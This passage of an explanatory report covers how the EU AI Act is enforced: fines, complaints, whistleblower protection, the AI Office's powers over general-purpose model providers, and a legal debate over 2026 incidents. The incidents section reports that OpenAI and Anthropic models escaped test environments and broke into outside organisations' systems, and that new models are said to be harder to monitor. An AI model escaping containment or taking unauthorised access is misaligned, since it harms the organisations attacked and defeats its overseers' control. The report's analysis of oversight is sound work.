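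This creates a steep jump in the maximum fine for growing companies. A company with 240 employees and a turnover of €50 million can be fined at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. If it grows to 260 employees and stays there, the maximum rises to €35 million. The legislators wrote in recital 6 that they wanted a smooth transition for companies that outgrow the SME category. They may have excluded prohibited practices from that transition because these are the Act's most serious breaches, but they kept the lower maximum for SMEs that commit them.

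All these figures are maximums. An authority has to consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate and what the company did to limit the harm. It can give a warning instead of a fine. Each member state decides how far it can fine its own public bodies, so a city council and a company that break the same prohibition may face very different penalties.

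The AI Office uses the same scale for the systems it supervises. Unlike national authorities, it can apply the 3% tier to breaches that Article 99(4) does not list, so it may be able to fine a company over AI literacy. It can also charge a company that ignores a binding order up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the large firm in the table, this would be about €2.7 million a day. The AI Office can recover the cost of its work from companies that broke the rules, but the fines go to the EU budget.

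These rules do not cover fines on providers for breaches of the duties for general-purpose models, which are in Article 101.

### How to report a breach

#### Complaints

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not a victim. For example, a consumer group or a competitor could report a chatbot that is presented as human. If the AI Office supervises the system, the complaint should go to that office.

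The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to an investigation or a decision. The GDPR, by contrast, lets people go to court if a data protection authority fails to deal with their complaint. Someone whose case involves personal data may therefore want to complain under both laws.

Finding the right authority can be difficult. If a woman in Copenhagen discovers an unlabelled deep fake of herself in an advertisement, her complaint belongs with a Danish authority because the advertiser had to label the video. This is true even if the advertiser made it with a chatbot that the AI Office supervises. According to Busse, she would have had nowhere to send that complaint in August 2026. The AI Office could have investigated whether the chatbot marked the video, but that would not have put a label on the advertisement.

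#### Companies that build on a model

Article 89 separately allows companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. For instance, if the American laboratory refused to tell the Lyon firm anything about its model's limits, the firm could report a breach of Article 53. It would have to describe the facts, name the provisions and explain why it thinks the laboratory broke them.

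These companies are well placed to notice missing or wrong documentation because they need it for their own work. But they depend on the provider for access and prices, so many will probably hesitate to use this right unless they can switch to another model.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about breaches that no customer could detect, such as a safety test that a company never ran. Article 87 applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work and reasonably believe their report is true. Employers may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them for reporting. An employer that takes such action against someone after a report must prove that it had another reason.

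A whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The AI Office opened a confidential online channel in November 2025, but protection under Article 87 started only on 2 August 2026. Telling the press is riskier because the EU Whistleblower Directive protects this only in some situations, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

The protection works through the national laws that implement the directive, so it is strongest for people who work in the EU. A safety researcher in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's channel, but EU law would do little to help her if her employer dismissed her under American law. This gap is considerable because most of the largest laboratories do much of their work in the United States.

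### Whether Brussels should supervise more

The legislators' main argument for the change was that the AI Office already supervises the models and the Commission already supervises the platforms, so one body should also supervise the AI systems closely tied to them (recitals 31 and 32). An AI lab's chatbot is much the same product in every member state, so 27 separate investigations would waste effort and might reach different conclusions. An authority also needs to understand the model to judge whether the chatbot's safeguards are adequate, and few national regulators can hire people with that expertise.

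The state of national supervision strengthens this argument. Marcelin reports that researchers worry the Act's mostly decentralised system could lead to uneven enforcement. The legal scholar Schrepel (2026) wrote in October, in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do. Under central supervision, a Belgian can report a laboratory's chatbot even though Belgium has no supervisory authority. But the Omnibus left most AI systems with the member states, so central supervision doesn't help a Belgian with a complaint about the start-up's app.

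The AI Office may not have enough staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The Omnibus states that the Office must receive "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

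The AI Office may also lack independence. It is part of the Commission, which wants to attract AI investment and negotiates trade agreements with the countries where the largest AI companies are based. An official who wants to fine an American AI company may therefore have colleagues who put trade or investment first. National authorities may not be independent either. The Act requires them to be independent and impartial, but Hungary has appointed its minister for enterprise development as its market surveillance authority.

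There is a fairly strong case for having the AI Office supervise these systems, but a weaker one for excluding all other authorities. If the Office is too busy or too cautious to pursue a chatbot, even a well-staffed national authority can only send a request and wait up to four months for an answer, and the Office may refuse. The legislators could have let national authorities act when the Office declined. Companies would then have risked conflicting orders from different countries, which the Omnibus was meant to prevent, but a refusal by the Office would not have ended public enforcement of the Act against a provider throughout the EU.

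## How the AI Office enforces the model rules

Only the European Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose AI model providers, and Article 88 of the AI Act requires it to do so through the AI Office. The Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them three weeks later, when it sent questions to more than 30 companies. By early December it had announced no formal proceedings against any of them. It was considering whether to open proceedings over AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests.

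### A year of duties without sanctions

Providers had to comply with the model rules from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine them started a year later. The recitals contain no reason for this gap. The delay gave companies time to adjust to the Code of Practice, which had appeared only three weeks before the duties began, and gave the AI Office time to recruit. During that year, a provider that released a new model without publishing a summary of its training data was breaking the law, but the Office could do little except ask it to comply.

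Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to act on alerts from the Act's scientific panel in the meantime, hoping that these outside experts would fill part of the gap. The plan can have had little effect, because the panel's members took up their posts only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The article on alerts also belongs to Chapter IX, so it did not formally apply until August 2026.

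The Office therefore relied on its technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office will continue and perhaps intensify them. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Office has been able to demand what it could previously only request.

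The Commission probably cannot fine a provider for a breach that ended before that date, because the rules on fines did not apply yet. It can act on a breach that continued afterwards, such as a training summary that is still missing.

### The Commission's powers

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor providers, including whether signatories follow the Code of Practice | At any time |
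| 90 | Follow up an alert from the scientific panel | When the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | When the information from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
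| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When this is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | When a provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

#### Alerts and requests for information

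The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable terms of 24 months. The panel must give reasons for an alert, but an alert does not oblige the AI Office to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its own work.

A request for information must state its purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request.

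It is unclear whether a company can safely ignore a first request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, companies do not have to answer a simple request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar arrangement for models, in which the Commission sends a second request before it fines a company for not answering.

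Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and providers must answer it. Article 101 allows a fine if they don't, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that a refusal is enough for one. The Commission may choose to be patient, but it is risky for a company to rely on this.

#### Evaluations

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check a provider's claims directly instead of relying on written information. It must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board first, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

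The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July. They entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers they regulate, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes. Under these rules, the Commission can ask for:

- access through a programming interface, the way ordinary business customers use a model
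- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it
- any level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The type of access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Testers may need only the programming interface to find out whether a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, but they would probably need the underlying model's weights to find out whether it would still refuse after someone retrained it.

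The Commission can also make a provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do. A provider that could read those logs might learn which questions the testers ask and adjust its model to them. But logs also help providers detect intruders, and providers of models with systemic risk must keep their models secure. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, raised this conflict when the Commission consulted on a draft. The final rules let the Commission restrict logging only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

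CCIA Europe also wanted the rules to make access to a model a last resort and to favor access through programming interfaces. The final text does neither, though Article 92 allows an evaluation to assess compliance only if the provider's information was insufficient.

Finding suitable experts may be difficult. The Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months, and many people who know how to test the most advanced models have presumably worked with the companies that make them. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without a separate selection procedure, but CCIA Europe objected that this could compromise their impartiality. For example, a panel member who had helped raise an alert about a model might later evaluate the same model.

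#### Orders to comply, restrict or withdraw

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, for example by publishing its training summary, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also request that the provider reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. A provider can avoid a request by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding.

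Article 93 expressly mentions restricting and withdrawing models, but the Commission cannot switch off a model on a server in California, so a company that refuses to withdraw one risks a fine. Even a willing company could not recall weights it has already published. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its powers ultimately amount to fines. This is too strong as a description of the law but closer to the truth in practice.

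Withdrawal would also affect companies that did nothing wrong. If the Commission made the American laboratory withdraw its language model, the Lyon firm would have to rebuild its CV-sorting tool on a different model. The Commission is therefore likely to prefer narrower measures, such as disabling one capability, if they are enough.

#### Interim measures

In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

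CCIA Europe argued that the Commission has no right to give itself this power, but the Commission kept the provision. CCIA Europe wrote that the AI Act and general EU product law allow such measures against AI systems but not against general-purpose models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers that the underlying law does not contain.

This objection is serious because the Act authorised the Commission to set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and a power to block a model seems to go beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request that a provider restrict a model, so an interim measure only brings this forward. If a provider challenged such an order, the EU courts would have to decide.

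#### Procedural rights

Article 94 gives model providers the same basic rights as other companies under EU product law. The Commission must explain its measures and tell the provider how to challenge them. It must hear the provider before acting or, if the case is too urgent, as soon as possible afterwards. This partly answers CCIA Europe's complaint that the interim measures lack a right to be heard.

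Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The final procedural rules give providers at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission can grant more. The draft rules set the minimum at 14 days, and CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks. A reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full documents in the file but may not share them with the provider. The exceptions are the authorities' internal documents and, in rare cases, particularly sensitive material.

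The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the breach is continuing, the five years start when it ends. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

#### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Unlike Article 99, Article 101 has no lower maximum for small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could in theory be fined almost four times that amount. But the fine must be proportionate to the breach and take into account its seriousness and duration.

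A provider can also be fined for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. A company that has complied with every other duty can therefore still be fined if it misleads the Office by describing its safety tests carelessly. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to decide in advance who will answer the Office's requests and who will check the answers.

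### Whether the Office has enough people

In June 2026 the Commission told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that more than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, Stan put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. The figures of 40 and 36 may count the same unit in different ways. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would roughly double the unit's capacity if they all did its work.

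The Office also has outside help. In its answer to Parliament, the Commission mentions the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support model testing, among other tasks.

Critics doubt that this is enough. Uuk reports that in November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from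 the market.

Staff numbers probably matter less than the ability to carry out an evaluation that a company would find hard to dispute. Forty specialists can read many answers, but testing even one frontier model thoroughly takes computing power, secure facilities and methods that are still developing. In late November the Office was still asking experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92 so far.

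### The first requests for information

Accounts differ on when the first requests went out. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August 2026. Others give 29 August, which cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. She did not name the day, but her statement fits Mätzler's date.

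More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Because this happened soon after several hacking incidents, it is easy to assume that the Commission questioned all of them about security. In fact, Virkkunen described two sets of questions:

- **Copyright.** The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.
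- **Safety and security.** The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of models after release.

Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions or say how many there were. She said some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so the Office may still be interested in a company that did not receive them.

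Mätzler found the requests less simple than their title suggests. He thinks they show that the Office expects companies to have used the year without sanctions to check whether the rules cover their models, prepare their documents and appoint an EU representative.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted by Foo (2026) said that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public.

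The two companies also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel about loss of control over AI, and the panel has since contributed questions.

The European Commission confirmed on 25 November that it had asked the companies about:

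- every case in which their models breached containment, not only the ones they had made public
- whether any of these cases affected the EU
- what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices as a result

It also wants information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news report that Uuk summarises.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies, which is fair in the everyday sense, but the Commission's questions are not charges. Legally, the Commission can request information, and even evaluate a model, without opening proceedings. It opens proceedings when it wants to be able to impose a fine, and doing so does not mean it has found a breach.

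Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission is preparing formal proceedings and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That was still the position on 6 December.

If the Commission opens proceedings, the timing could be a problem because both companies disclosed these incidents before 2 August 2026, when the rules on fines began to apply. The Commission would have a stronger case if it used the incidents as evidence that a company's security or risk assessment remained inadequate after that date. Later incidents could also matter. According to MLex, another incident involving OpenAI's models, this time at a German website, came to light around the end of August.

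### Does the Act cover a model that a company is still testing?

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to either incident, because both happened during testing. Their case can be set out like this:

1. The model duties bind providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market.
2. Placing on the market means supplying a model in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of business.
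3. A company that only tests a model itself has not supplied it to anyone.
4. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the model is on the market.
5. This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape is not a test of that kind.
6. So the duties to assess risks, secure the model and report serious incidents did not apply yet.

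The argument is strong if the facts fit it, but premises 1, 3 and 5 are all open to challenge.

#### Was the model already on the market?

The third premise holds only if the company had not released the model. Accounts of the OpenAI incident differ on this. MLex describes the models as unreleased, while Stan reports that one of the two was Sol, OpenAI's flagship model.

A version that nobody outside the company had used might still count as released, because the European Commission's guidelines count everything from the same main training run as one model. If OpenAI had released an earlier version from the same run, the duties would already have applied, and they last for the model's whole lifecycle. The exclusion would not apply, because it covers only activities before a model reaches the market.

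This is probably the Commission's easiest route. It depends on non-public technical facts that the companies know, such as which training run produced each model. The companies could still dispute the guidelines, which are not binding.

#### Can internal use count as placing on the market?

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing like that at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. It intends to decide case by case.

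The best support for this view is recital 97, under which the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties may apply to internal use that fails either condition. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write the code of its commercial chatbot might fail the first. An agent that breaks into another organisation's systems and reaches personal data there would affect people's rights, so its use might fail the second.

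There are two good replies. First, a recital cannot override an article, and the article requires a company to *supply* the model on the EU market. A laboratory that tests a model on its own computers in the United States does not seem to supply it to anyone in Europe. Second, Recital 97 deals with companies that use a model in their work, whereas Article 2(8) deals specifically with testing. A court would normally give a specific rule in an article more weight than an implication in a recital.

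#### Does the exclusion end when the model escapes?

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world. The exclusion arguably exists because tests inside a company do not endanger outsiders. That reason no longer holds once an agent attacks another company's systems. The last sentence of Article 2(8) also shows that legislators did not want to exempt real-world tests.

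The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check whether the system complies. An escape fits this definition badly. The company did not plan it, and breaking into Hugging Face was presumably not an intended purpose. A court could still hold that an attack on outsiders is no longer "testing" at all, so the exclusion does not cover it. Even then, the model would not be on the market, so the company would not be its provider.

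#### Duties that start before release

Some model duties clearly start before release, which weakens the first premise. The duty to notify the Commission of a model's training compute can apply even before the main training run, and the Commission expects companies to assess risks from that run onwards. Both would make little sense if the Act did not cover a model until its release.

The companies could answer that the notification duty is a special rule with its own wording. They could also accept that they must prepare their risk assessment before launch, but argue that they break the law only if they release a model without an adequate one.

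If all five premises hold, the Act's duty to report serious incidents does not require a company to tell the AI Office that an unreleased model has escaped, even if the model has caused serious harm. The company would have to report the same incident if it had released the model the day before. Both companies informed the Commission this time, but another company might not, and a voluntary report can leave out whatever the company chooses.

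Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, accepts that this reading of the law might be correct. If the exclusion is that broad, he told MLex, the Act "would need to be updated", because the danger begins when the technology exists, not when a company offers it to the public. He also said the Commission's case-by-case approach gives companies too little legal certainty.

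If a model really was unreleased and the company tested it only outside the EU, the lawyers who say the Act does not apply probably have the better reading of its text. That result is unsatisfactory, but the Act's articles give the Commission little basis for arguing otherwise. The Commission's position is much stronger if the model shared a training run with one already on the market.

#### What a decision would settle

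The AI Office can ask questions despite the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide other models on the EU market, and how a company contains its experiments is good evidence of how well it protects those models. The companies could refuse a question only if it was unrelated to any model the Act covers.

If the Commission fined one of these companies for breaching its duties during a test, it would have to explain how it interprets "placing on the market" and the exclusion in Article 2(8). The decision would bind only that company, though other laboratories would surely study it. The company could challenge the decision in the EU courts, which could rule on whether internal use can count as placing a model on the market, whether an escape ends the exclusion, and whether companies must report incidents involving unreleased models.

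A case could also end without answering any of these questions. The Commission might accept commitments from the company, or fine it only for a misleading reply. The courts might find that the model was already on the market, without ruling on unreleased ones. Then only a change to the Act could give Lagodinsky the certainty he wants.
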